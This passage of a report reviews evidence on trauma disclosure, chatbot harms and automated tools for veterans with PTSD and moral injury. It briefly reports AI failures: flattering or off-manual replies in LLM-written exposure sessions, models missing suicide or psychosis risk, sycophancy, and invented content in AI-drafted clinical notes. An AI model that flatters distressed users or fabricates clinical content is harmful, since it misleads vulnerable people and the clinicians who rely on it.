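The most detailed figures come from *Symptom exacerbations in trauma-focused treatments* (Larsen, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues, 2016), which tracked 192 women who had survived rape or assault through prolonged exposure or one of two versions of CPT. The women filled in a 51-point PTSD questionnaire about once a week. The researchers counted any rise of more than 6.15 points, the questionnaire's threshold for reliable change.

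Such a rise occurred in 20% of the women in prolonged exposure, 29% of those in CPT with a written account of the trauma, and 15% of those in CPT without one. These differences could be due to chance. About 15% of the women had a rise before the second session, when nobody had started exposure or writing, so recounting the trauma can't explain every increase.

After 64% of the rises, the score had dropped back by the next assessment, and only four women never had a matching fall. Women whose symptoms rose were no more likely to leave treatment, and their average score still fell from 30 to 15. But only 53% of them were free of PTSD at the end, compared with 87% of the others. A rise is therefore a good reason to check on a patient, but not usually a reason to stop treatment. The study left out 37 women, most of whom had dropped out before the fourth session, and some of them may have left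 because they felt worse.

Trauma-focused therapy does not appear to worsen PTSD symptoms on average by mid-treatment. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of PTSD symptoms at mid-treatment* (Purnell, Graham and colleagues, 2024) combined 23 trials and found that patients halfway through therapy were doing about as well as the comparison groups or slightly better (an effect of –0.16, where negative values favour therapy). In the nine military trials the effect was –0.09, with a margin of error from –0.47 to 0.28, so a small average worsening among military patients remains possible. More than a fifth of the people in the 23 trials did not complete the mid-treatment assessment.

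Lasting deterioration is rarer in therapy than on a waiting list. *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder* (Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina, 2022) found that 0.8% of treated patients had worse PTSD at the end of treatment than at the start, compared with 11% of people who got no treatment. However, only 56 of the 157 trials that might have qualified reported on harm. The result can also depend on the measure. In one trial that Larsen and colleagues describe, 20% of people on the waitlist got worse according to a clinician's interview, but none did according to their own questionnaires.

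There is little evidence specific to veterans. Larsen and colleagues cite a study of group therapy in which symptoms rose in 30% of veterans, but it had only 20 participants. Hoppen and colleagues describe a larger group therapy trial in a military sample, in which researchers checked for worsening at every session. They attributed 73% of the deterioration in group CPT to the treatment, compared with 33% in present-centred therapy, and concluded that the harm didn't last. None of these analyses looked separately at people distressed by something they had done, or counted patients whose guilt got worse.

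Some of the clearest accounts of re-traumatisation among veterans come from the disability claims process. In *The "trauma pitch"*, veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan said that having to tell strangers about their trauma made their symptoms worse. One said that a single bad interaction "would ruin my whole week", and another called the process "unplanned exposure therapy". The evidence comes from interviews, without symptom scores, but the veterans describe a situation therapists try to avoid, in which someone gives a detailed account to a listener who seems to doubt it and gets no help afterwards.

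### Single-session debriefing

The best-known warning about one-off disclosure comes from trials of psychological debriefing. In debriefing, a counsellor meets people soon after a disaster or accident, asks them to go through what happened and how they felt, and explains common reactions. A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) covered 15 trials and found that a single session neither prevented PTSD nor reduced distress. In one trial, with burn patients, 26% of those who were debriefed had PTSD 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who were not. The debriefed patients had more severe burns and more symptoms to begin with, which may explain some of the difference.

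Adler and colleagues (2008) tested group debriefing with American peacekeepers in Kosovo. The debriefing did not speed recovery compared with a stress-management class or surveys alone.

A veteran who tells a chatbot everything in one night and never mentions it again is doing something closer to debriefing than to prolonged exposure, in which the patient returns to the memory many times and discusses it afterwards. The comparison is loose, because debriefing happens within days or weeks of the event and the veteran's memory may be 20 years old. Still, the trials don't support the idea that telling everything once is enough.

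### What a therapist does to keep exposure safe

Exposure is hard even with a therapist present. In *Understanding stakeholder views on dialectical behavior therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, an interview study of a treatment that includes exposure, every patient described a temporary increase in symptoms when exposure began, such as nightmares, flashbacks and dissociation (feeling cut off from one's body or surroundings). The intensity surprised some patients even though their therapists had prepared them.

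Therapists limit the risk in several ways. Some are procedural steps that software can follow quite well, but others depend on seeing the patient.

| Safeguard | What a therapist does | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Explains why recounting may help and warns that symptoms may rise | Give the same explanation |
| Pacing | Asks for a distress rating about every five minutes, limits the recounting to 30–45 minutes and discusses it afterwards | Run the timer and ask for ratings, but the user can quit before the discussion |
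| Grounding | Brings the patient's attention back to the present, for example by asking what he can see in the room | Offer the exercise if the user reports a need for it |
| Noticing dissociation | Watches for a blank stare, a flat voice or a long silence | Detect a gap in typing, but not the reason for it |
| Following up | Asks about the week at the next session and contacts a patient who doesn't come | Send a message, or alert a member of staff if the service has one |

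PTSD Resolution, a charity that provides therapy to British veterans, makes a similar point in *The Chatbot Doesn't Know You* (2026), which lists "the pause before an answer" among the things its therapists notice and a chatbot can't. The charity has an interest in the comparison, and it offers no test of how reliably therapists notice such things. But the argument is plausible for text. If the soldier stops typing after "I looked in the back seat", the text alone doesn't show whether he has gone to make tea or is reliving the checkpoint.

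### Can an LLM write a safe exposure session?

*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real sessions of prolonged exposure with 200 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024, wrote both the therapist's and the patient's lines. The researchers measured features such as turn-taking and sentence length, and estimated how well the dialogues handled avoidance and distress. They also searched some of the invented sessions for departures from the treatment manual, and a licensed psychotherapist reviewed what they found.

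In the invented sessions, therapist and patient took turns in almost the same pattern as in real ones, but the average turn was only a third as long, partly because real patients sometimes talk at length without interruption. The manual review found subtler faults. In one dialogue, the therapist took over telling the patient's story. In others, the therapist let the patient avoid the hard part, asked for distress ratings incorrectly, or interrupted the patient's recall to comment on it. A comment like "That's a really powerful insight" pulls the patient out of the memory during exposure, even though it sounds supportive.

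BN and colleagues tested whether real and invented exposure therapy sessions differed on ten measures, and treated very low *p*-values as signs of "strong alignment". In this kind of test, a low *p*-value indicates that the two sets differ. The invented sessions therefore differed from real ones in emotional engagement, the handling of avoidance and the guidance of exposure, among other things. There was no clear difference in the fall in distress over a session, which BN and colleagues saw as a possible weakness. These results don't support their conclusion that the model captured the main elements of the therapy.

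The manual review is better evidence, although the researchers published examples rather than a count and did not check whether different reviewers would agree. No patient took part, so the study can't show that an LLM would make the same mistakes with a real veteran or that they would harm the veteran. It does suggest ordinary testers could miss such mistakes, because the faulty replies read well.

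### Whether trials looked for harm

When a trial reports no harm, the researchers may not have checked for it. Researchers call any unwanted change in health during a trial an adverse event, whether or not the treatment caused it. Psychotherapy researchers were slow to record these events. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, a 2014 review of publicly funded British research, found that none of 14 completed psychological trials mentioned them. Reporting is still incomplete. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a review from July 2026, found information on adverse events in only 10 of 40 studies.

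*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* lists adverse events for digital treatment trial by trial. One trial with 3,755 participants recorded none, while another recorded 54 among 74 people. The counts vary so much that they must partly reflect how hard researchers looked. In any group of several thousand, somebody's mental health will get worse within a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the treatment, so a count of zero reflects the method of counting more than the treatment's safety.

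The same review includes a few trials of online trauma programmes:

- Krupnick and colleagues tested online writing therapy with 34 veterans. The review records no serious adverse events, but gives the number of other adverse events as "not reported".
- Trottier and colleagues tested a guided online course with 21 people, and the entry is the same.
- Bragesjö and colleagues tested a short online version of prolonged exposure with 102 people soon after a trauma. They recorded 98 adverse events, which affected 31% of the treatment group and 22% of the comparison group. The difference could be due to chance.

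Other researchers who looked for harm also found it. *Early‐stage randomised controlled trial of therapist‐supported online cognitive therapy*, a small trial with young people, linked seven adverse reactions to the treatment. Six were temporary increases in PTSD symptoms after participants worked on their trauma memories. Nobody in either group had reliably worse PTSD at 16 weeks. This is encouraging, but each participant had a therapist, and the trial was far too small to detect a rare lasting harm.

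These reviews don't report how many digital PTSD trials failed to look for harm. The closest figure comes from Hoppen and colleagues, who found no information on harm in 64% of PTSD therapy trials of all kinds. They also found early signs that treatment through technology may be less safe than in-person treatment. When they excluded trials of therapy delivered mainly online, trauma-focused therapy had a clearly lower risk of lasting deterioration at follow-up than active comparison treatments. The difference was no longer statistically significant with those trials included. Few online trials had reported on harm, so this result could change with more data.

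A British trial of an app for women veterans includes a more systematic check for harm. According to its protocol, *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management*, researchers will flag anyone whose depression becomes severe or whose suicidal thoughts become frequent at week 6 or week 10. This should catch some serious harm, but it would miss a woman who gets worse in week 2, deletes the app and ignores the questionnaires. It would also miss worse nightmares or guilt in a woman whose depression score stayed below the severe range.

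### What researchers know about harm from chatbots

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), the review SmarterArticles reported on, is the most complete survey of chatbot harms. Published in August 2026, it screened 3,137 records from five databases and included 119 papers. A scoping review describes what researchers have studied and doesn't calculate an average effect. This one excluded papers about benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

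| Subject | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and opinion |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Mostly replies to invented messages |
| Reliance on AI for thinking | 15 | Surveys, interviews and a few experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Mostly surveys at one point in time |
| Delusions or psychosis | 7 | Argument, plus one test with invented messages |

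The evidence is weakest on the most serious harms. Researchers have shown that chatbots can respond badly to someone who is suicidal or delusional, but Diel and colleagues found no research establishing how much such replies worsen users' symptoms. A person might follow bad advice or ignore it. Most tests also send only one message in a new conversation, whereas a veteran may have been talking to the same chatbot for months. Replies can get worse over a long conversation, so short tests may make a chatbot look safer than it is.

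In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how six models responded to messages that would require a therapist to stop and assess the danger. Four licensed therapists wrote the messages, on subjects such as suicide, violence towards others, domestic abuse and hearing voices. Reviewers rated 30 replies from each model for whether each one named the risk, expressed concern, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific resource and invited further conversation.

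Claude 3.7 named the risk in every reply. On the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 out of 1, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.67, and GPT-4.1, Grok and Llama 3.3 all scored below 0.5. GPT-4.1 was also the only model to express empathy in every reply, so its sympathetic replies did not always address the danger. When someone described hearing voices that told them to do awful things, it replied that it was very sorry but unable to provide the support they needed. Shah and colleagues concluded that none of the models met a satisfactory clinical standard.

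Adding separate AI systems to detect and assess risk may help a therapy chatbot respond to danger. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, built descriptions of suicidal thoughts, partner violence and drug or alcohol misuse from the experiences of 180 people. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were good at identifying the type of risk, but less good at judging suicide risk than the other two. The researchers then gave a GPT-4o therapy chatbot a second AI system to watch for danger and a third to work through a set of questions about it. The chatbot completed the full assessment in most simulated conversations. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the same chatbot had picked up only a minority of the risks that a human reader did.

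Handling most cases well is not good enough for a tool that nobody supervises. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. If a chatbot mishandled even 1% of those cases, more than 10,000 people would be affected.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, even those in the April 2026 paper, so the scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot would respond to a veteran in December 2026. The test messages were also not specific to veterans, who may hint at suicide by saying, for example, that they have given away their medals or that their squad is waiting for them.

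### Dependence and avoiding people

It is hard to establish whether chatbots make people dependent. Diel and colleagues describe a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users had light to moderate dependence. But the questionnaires in this field often use items adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against a clinical assessment. Someone who uses a chatbot every day because it helps could score as dependent.

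It is also unclear whether chatbot use causes distress or distress leads people to use chatbots. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 people, the assigned type of use had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Both results are consistent with distressed people turning to chatbots. The main studies involved adolescents, students and users of companion apps, so they provide little evidence about veterans.

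For someone with moral injury, the greater risk may be avoidance that feels like openness. The checkpoint soldier could confess to a chatbot every night, feel relieved and never tell his wife why he won't drive the children. In a company's records, his use would look the same as that of a man rehearsing for his first therapy appointment. Some AI users in the survey by Ueda and colleagues reported seeing a professional less often, but the survey can't distinguish between these two kinds of use.

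Losing access to a chatbot can also harm users. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 users, who described the loss as something like the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion in another app. A veteran who had talked about a shooting only with a chatbot would lose the one place they had discussed it.

### Confidentiality, careers and possible crimes

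A therapist's notes have legal protections that a chat history may lack. Diel and colleagues point out that HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, doesn't automatically cover chatbots, even those marketed for mental health support. A company may store conversations, use them to train models or sell information from them. Even with names removed, other details can identify a person. For example, someone with access to a unit's records might recognize a service member from a conversation that mentions a checkpoint, the month and the deaths of four civilians.

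Serving personnel often fear that what they disclose will affect their work. A soldier might use a phone that his employer issued, or that a colleague could pick up, to tell a chatbot that he no longer trusts himself with a weapon. Most of the privacy papers in the review are general arguments, and the review describes the actual level of harm as unclear. It gives no figures on military careers, so this research doesn't show whether anyone has been denied a promotion or lost a security clearance because of such disclosures.

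The danger is greater when the disclosure may describe a crime. In American federal courts, a privilege generally keeps what patients tell their psychotherapists out of evidence. A veteran can't count on that protection with a commercial chatbot, and a court could order the company to hand over the conversation. Murder can usually be prosecuted no matter how much time has passed, so the soldier who fired in anger might be creating evidence against himself by telling a chatbot about it.

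Even the soldier who had three seconds to decide could get into legal trouble over what he tells a support tool. If he says "I murdered that family", a therapist would treat it as a belief to explore, but an investigator could take it as a confession. Developers could reduce this risk by storing less of what users say and by explaining who can read their answers before asking about the event. However, that warning would also discourage some people from saying what they most need to say.

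### The risk of doing nothing

Defenders of digital tools reply that going without treatment is dangerous too. Hoppen and colleagues' figures support this, since about one in nine people got worse while waiting. PTSD Resolution, which opposes using chatbots as therapists, acknowledges that NHS waiting lists are still long and that a chatbot is available at three in the morning. Its clients wait an average of 12 days, but many veterans have no such service nearby or don't know about it.

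Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. A review of 71 studies of PTSD treatment in children and adolescents found that deterioration was very rare. The University of Münster's *Negative side effects of psychological treatments are rare* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that fear of confronting traumatic memories keeps some families away from treatment and may make the disorder more likely to become chronic. Veterans who read that talking about trauma is dangerous might likewise put off a therapy that would help them.

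But the trials behind these figures compared waiting with psychological treatment, most of it face to face, not with a chatbot. They show that veterans on a waiting list are at risk, but not that a chatbot lowers that risk. A direct test would offer a chatbot to randomly chosen veterans on a waiting list, then count how many people with and without the offer got worse, attempted suicide or missed their appointment. Researchers would have to trace the people who stopped answering, because they are the most likely to have come to harm.

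## How military and veterans' services use automated tools

The VA's automated tools mostly serve its staff. They search health records for people at risk of suicide, draft clinical notes and train the people who answer crisis calls. Veterans can also use the VA's self-help apps, and Saudi Arabia's defence ministry has built an avatar that talks to soldiers. These tools fit into different steps of the support pathway. The pathway starts with noticing a problem and continues through screening, referral, treatment and follow-up, with crisis help available at any point.

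| Step | Tool | Status | Who can act on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | REACH VET, which searches VA health records | In use | Coordinators and clinicians |
| Noticing a problem | VSignals, which searches survey answers for signs of crisis | In use | VA support staff |
| Screening | Molhim, an avatar that guides soldiers through the PCL-5 | Pilot in Saudi Arabia | The soldier, and any clinician who sees the report |
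| Screening | LLM estimates of PTSD severity | Research | Nobody yet |
| Self-help | PTSD Coach | In use | The user |
| Treatment | Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes of appointments | VA pilot | The clinician |
| Treatment | VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | In use | The member of staff who typed the request |
| Crisis | Simulated conversations for training responders | In use | The trainee |
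| Crisis | Analysis of crisis-line calls | In development at the VA | Nobody yet |

### Finding veterans at risk of suicide

REACH VET, the VA's best-known AI tool, is a statistical model that identifies the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk of suicide. It was launched in 2017 and does not communicate with veterans. According to The Hospitalist, it analyses more than 60 variables from each patient's health record. A version released in 2025 added variables including military sexual trauma and violence by a partner.

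Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) describes how staff respond when the model flags a veteran. The veteran's name appears on a dashboard for the REACH VET coordinator, a position every VA medical facility must have. Staff may first review the record and decide that no contact is necessary. Otherwise, the coordinator works with the veteran's clinician to contact the veteran and write a safety plan. The conversation has no script, and the veteran can decline whatever the clinician offers. A VA official told a congressional hearing that veterans the model misses can still get help through ordinary screening (Government Executive, 2025).

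The model probably flags many of the same veterans month after month. In 2024 it identified roughly 6,700 veterans a month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is already using AI to identify and assist veterans in crisis* (2024). In February that year, the VA's technology chief, Worthington (2024), told Congress that the model had identified over 117,000 people since 2017. By September 2025 the total was over 130,000, an increase of only about 700 people a month. If the monthly figure held steady, around nine in ten flags were for veterans the model had flagged before. A repeated flag may be justified, because high risk can last for years, but it gives the clinician little new information.

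The main evidence that the programme helps comes from a 2021 study of 173,313 veterans. Many people the model flags would improve anyway, so the researchers used a triple-differences design, which compares changes across groups and periods to isolate a programme's effect. Veterans in the programme had more outpatient visits and safety plans, and fewer emergency visits, psychiatric admissions and suicide attempts. This design gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the VA didn't assign veterans to the programme at random. Worthington also didn't list fewer deaths among the benefits.

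The model uses only the records the VA has, so it misses the many veterans who die by suicide without recent VA care. Moral injury is also hard to find in a health record because it isn't a diagnosis. If the checkpoint soldier is a VA patient, the model may flag him for depression or a past suicide attempt, but the shooting can't affect his score if he has never told a clinician about it.

VSignals, the VA's customer survey system, analyses veterans' written survey answers and alerts staff to signs of a mental health or housing crisis. John Boerstler, who used to run the VA's customer experience office, told Nextgov/FCW that these alerts had saved around 5,000 lives. The number of alerts can't show how many lives were saved, because most people in a crisis survive it. Estimating that would require a comparison with similar veterans whose answers set off no alert.

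In 2024 the VA was also developing software to search clinicians' notes for veterans who had access to a gun and were addicted to opioids. A clinician would read the original note before acting, and might then suggest that the veteran leave the gun or ammunition with a friend. The VA had considered asking every patient about guns, but thought the question might worry people. The software would instead use what patients had already volunteered to their clinicians, presumably without expecting a program to search for it.

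### Screening with an avatar

Saudi Arabia's Molhim talks to soldiers through an avatar made from recordings of an actor in traditional Saudi dress (Ozel, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent*). An LLM writes what the avatar says, but it can move the conversation only to steps the developers have allowed. A webcam takes one picture each time the soldier speaks, so the avatar's reply can take his facial expression into account. The system doesn't store the pictures or use them to assess him.

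The conversation starts with a greeting and a safety check. If the soldier seems to be in danger, the avatar encourages him to contact emergency services or someone he trusts. Otherwise it explains the PCL-5, and he fills in the questionnaire on the screen. Ordinary software adds up the score, which avoids the risk of an LLM getting it wrong. The avatar then invites him to talk about his experiences, leads him through a short grounding exercise and summarises the conversation. He can skip the talking and the grounding, or stop at any point. Therapists asked for several of these choices, and had the developers rename the "risk assessment" a "safety check".

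The part of the session where the soldier talks freely is the riskiest for someone with moral injury. The avatar is instructed to reflect what he says and validate his emotions. After a confession of killing, these responses could easily become the moral reassurance that Gray and colleagues warned about. The report at the end of the session also includes an LLM's analysis of the user's "cognitive distortions". The soldier who fired in anger could read that his guilt is a thinking error, even though no therapist has asked him about the warning shot.

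Molhim's developers work mainly for the Ministry of Defence, which also employs the soldiers. Because soldiers may fear for their careers, the developers added a private mode that keeps no record of the session. This should make it easier for soldiers to answer honestly, but without a record the service can't check on them afterwards, so they have to arrange their own follow-up.

In the pilot study, returning soldiers watched therapists demonstrate Molhim and then gave their opinions. Ozel and colleagues regard the results as early evidence that soldiers and clinicians find Molhim acceptable, safe and useful. But soldiers reveal much less about themselves by watching a demonstration than by describing their symptoms to a defence ministry's computer. The pilot therefore can't show whether they would tell Molhim more than they would write on a paper form, or whether they would go on to seek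 treatment.

### Estimating PTSD from what people say

Some researchers want to estimate PTSD severity from a person's own account instead of from a questionnaire. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 LLMs transcripts of recorded interviews with 1,437 people. They compared each model's estimates with the people's scores on a PTSD questionnaire.

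The best versions' estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with the questionnaire scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so they accounted for about 23% of the differences between people. GPT-5's average error was a little under 8 points, only slightly better than the 8.0 points of a much smaller model that researchers had trained specifically for this task. The LLMs did better when their instructions included definitions of the symptoms and background on the interviews. Without such context, their accuracy could fall by as much as 40%.

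An error of 8 points matters most near the threshold for probable PTSD. A veteran whose true PCL-5 score was 33 might be scored at 25, well below the threshold, or at 41. Two human experts rated 187 of the interviews, and their ratings agreed less closely with the questionnaires than the best LLM estimates did. This is a good result for the models, but it also suggests that an interview may leave out much of what the questionnaire covers.

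For most veterans, filling in the PCL-5 would be easier and more accurate than having their symptoms estimated from speech, and it takes about ten minutes. Estimates from speech could be useful between appointments, or where a service has recordings but no questionnaires. They would be less useful for moral injury, because a person may talk at length about the war and leave out the event he is ashamed of. Kaliosis and colleagues tested only for PTSD, and their participants were not specifically veterans.

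### Self-help and the clinical guidelines

A veteran who screens positive can download PTSD Coach while waiting for an appointment. The app is also used far beyond the VA, and an early study of its use found more than 150,000 downloads in 86 countries. Download counts don't show how many users were veterans, opened the app more than once or got better, so the trials described earlier are a much better guide to its effects. No clinician will act on the app's scores unless the user shows them to someone.

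The current joint guideline on PTSD from the VA and the Department of Defense, issued in 2023, recommends delivering proven therapies by secure video. It makes no recommendation for or against mobile apps and other self-help because the evidence is insufficient. The VA still offers free apps as coping aids, which is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes them for treatment.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatment, tells clinicians in its 2018 guideline to consider computerised trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, with a practitioner's support, for adults who prefer it to face-to-face therapy. The trauma must have happened more than three months earlier, and patients should not have severe symptoms, especially dissociation, or be at risk of harming themselves or others.

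Spring fits that description. PTSD Coach doesn't, because it isn't trauma-focused, and neither does an LLM chatbot that a veteran uses alone. The conditions would also exclude many of the veterans described here who most need help, including anyone with moral injury who is thinking about suicide. Someone has to assess the patient before offering the programme, and neither guideline assigns this assessment to software.

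### Software for therapists

Most of the software used during treatment is for the therapist. The VA is piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which records an appointment and drafts the note for the medical record. It may let a therapist look at the patient instead of a keyboard. A patient about to describe a killing may want to know that software is recording the appointment and what happens to the recording.

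Research projects are trying to support the therapy itself. Stanford's CREATE Center, in which Rush is a partner, is developing AI tools for use with established PTSD treatments. Simulated patients such as Blake could also help train therapists, although Blake's exercises cover suicide risk rather than trauma therapy. For prolonged exposure, a clinician dashboard could collect a patient's distress ratings and homework before each session, so that the therapist could see that the checkpoint soldier had stopped driving again and ask him why.

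Errors in such tools would reach the patient through the therapist, who might not notice them. If an AI summary of the soldier's first appointment left out the warning shot, a new therapist relying on it could spend weeks helping him make amends for a murder he didn't commit.

### The Inspector General's review

The best account of how VA staff use LLMs comes from the VA Office of Inspector General. In a January memo, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the office warned that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. It published the full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on 11 June.

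The review covered two general-purpose chat tools: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both are for staff, not veterans. The VA allows staff to enter patient information. A clinician might paste in an appointment transcript, ask for a draft note and copy the result into the patient's record.

Nobody knows how often this happens, because the VA has no means of measuring clinical use. The inspectors looked instead at an internal app where staff shared their prompts (the instructions they give the chat tools). Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. Because enthusiasts chose to share these prompts, they are examples of what staff do with the tools and can't be used to estimate how common each use is.

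The VA classified Ambient AI Scribe as "high-impact", a federal category for AI that may significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. That classification requires testing before use, an assessment of possible harm, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. VA GPT and Copilot Chat do some of the same work as the scribe, but the VA did not classify them as high-impact, so none of these requirements applied to them.

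VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and said users were responsible for checking the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while an LLM writes new text. The inspectors have the better argument, because a clinician who follows a link can see who wrote the page, but a sentence in an AI-drafted note may have no source.

To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cited a study of LLMs writing clinical notes. It found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the inventions were serious enough that they could affect diagnosis or treatment. The rate of serious inventions was therefore about 0.7%. If that rate is per sentence, there would be about one serious invention in every three notes of 50 sentences. The models also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. The study didn't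 test the VA's tools, and newer models may make fewer errors, but the VA had no figures of its own for comparison.

The people responsible for patient safety had little part in introducing the tools. The AI lead at the VA's National Center for Patient Safety had held only one meeting on AI with the office in charge of digital health. The inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched the system that staff use to report errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. This isn't reassuring, because the system had no category for AI errors and the VA had no way to tell which records an AI had helped to write. The review identified a risk to patients but found no patient harmed by an AI error.

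One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". There is a case for this, because federal policy directs agencies to remove needless barriers to AI, and clinicians who spend less time on notes have more time for patients. But the same policy requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. Hospitals could do much the same as the inspectors, who used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents with standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, then checked the output against the originals.

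The report made three recommendations to the head of the VA's health service:

- Define which clinical uses of general-purpose chat tools are acceptable, who oversees them and how to limit the risks.
- Consider whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should also cover chat tools in clinical use.
- Add AI risks to existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI errors.

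The VA agreed "in principle" with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. It promised guidance on testing, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse. It has already added a patient safety representative to an AI committee and safety information to the material that accompanies new tools. It is also working with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the error-reporting system they share. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, so clinicians may be using the tools for months before they have the new rules.

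### Does the VA have a therapy chatbot?

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI. According to MeriTalk, the VA's 2025 inventory lists 367 uses: 138 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were still in development or purchasing, and 72 had been retired. Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* that the VA classified 215 of the 367 uses as high-impact.

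Veterans can talk to one of these systems, the chatbot on VA.gov. The Air Force Times version of Oliverio's article describes it as a self-service tool for finding information, completing tasks and reaching support services. The VA classifies it as high-impact, but it isn't a therapy tool. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) describes suicide-prevention and record-keeping tools, all for staff. Neither article mentions a therapy chatbot for veterans, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the VA has none, because the articles don't describe all 367 entries in the inventory.

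It would fit what the VA has said about its plans. Kaeli Yuen, who led AI health products in the VA's technology office, said in 2024 that she knew of no generative chatbots talking directly to veterans. CDO Magazine quotes her as saying the department would move cautiously until it understood the risks better. Veterans' organisations also want people to stay in charge. An official of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told Oliverio that AI "needs to be a tool, not an employee", and wanted the VA to keep checking each system's accuracy for at least a year after introducing it.

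If the VA did want a therapy chatbot, it could not yet choose one with regulatory approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not authorised any AI chatbot for mental health care, according to a short *Science & Tech Spotlight* review published on 20 November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up the review of their chatbots but doesn't guarantee approval. GAO cites experts who think it is too early to replace professional care with any chatbot.

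GAO also warns that no single measure eliminates sycophancy. Developers can reduce it through training and instructions. Users can also change some settings, but that is a lot to expect of a veteran in distress.

### Handing over to a person in a crisis

A veteran in crisis in the United States can reach a human responder by dialling 988 and pressing 1, texting 838255 or using the Veterans Crisis Line's online chat. The VA runs the line and employs the responders. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* examined three federal hotlines and found that contacts generally rose during the 2025 financial year, while the agencies responsible for them lost some staff. Groups representing users still reported consistent service.

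AI helps to prepare these responders but doesn't replace them. ReflexAI, the company behind Blake, was among the winners of a VA suicide-prevention competition launched in 2022. Its entry was a simulation in which crisis responders practise their skills. The VA is also developing software to analyse the sound and wording of crisis calls for signs of imminent suicide risk, and to assess how effective responders' help is. An alert during a call might help a responder notice a hint they had missed, but it could also distract them from the caller.

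An app or chatbot outside the crisis line needs a way to connect the user to a person. The weakest method is to display a phone number, which leaves the user to make the call and start again with a stranger. A better handover would connect the user directly and, with permission, pass on what they had already said. The checkpoint soldier may have needed an hour to type "I murdered that family", and he may hang up if he has to repeat it to the responder.

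ChatGPT lets users name a trusted contact for the service to alert if they appear to be in serious danger. This could help veterans who would never call a crisis line, but the contact, a friend or relative, may be asleep or not know what to do. The feature also works only if the user chose a contact before the crisis. A soldier who named his wife might hold back when talking to ChatGPT for fear that she would find out about a shooting he was involved in.

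### Services in Britain and Australia

British veterans use the NHS like everyone else, rather than a separate health system like the VA, and a family doctor may not know that a patient served. A model like REACH VET would be harder to run there because the NHS would first have to identify which patients are veterans. England does have a specialist NHS mental health service for veterans, Op COURAGE, and they can refer themselves to it.

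British services usually involve a person in the digital support they offer veterans, such as Togetherall and Spring. The forums run for Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs also involve a person. The department funds Open Arms, a counselling service for veterans and their families, and has an Australian version of PTSD Coach. In both countries veterans can use an app alone, but the more demanding support includes someone who can respond if problems arise.

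These arrangements are hard to rank. The VA can search millions of records for people in danger, which Britain can't easily do, but the search misses veterans who never use VA hospitals. An anonymous British forum may reach some people who avoid official care, though its moderators know only what members choose to post. Saudi Arabia's avatar could screen soldiers who would never approach a therapist, if they trust the ministry that built it.

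### Official care and commercial access

OpenAI promotes a free year of ChatGPT Plus to veterans for help with careers and benefits. These are sensible uses for an LLM, and worries about money or work can make any mental health problem harder to bear. But this is a commercial offer, not health care, and it includes no assessment, treatment plan or appointment.

The VA has approved Copilot Chat for its clinicians, who have professional duties and a patient record to check its drafts against. A veteran who uses ChatGPT at home has neither, even if the underlying model is just as good. The conversation also doesn't go into the veteran's VA record, where REACH VET could use it, though some veterans will see that as an advantage.

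Veterans can use the free ChatGPT subscription for more than job applications. A veteran who asks it to turn his army experience into a CV will need to say what he did in Iraq. He might list the convoys he led and the soldiers he trained, and then start to describe what happened at a checkpoint, which he had never told anyone. VA staff would not know he had disclosed it and could not ring him the next day.
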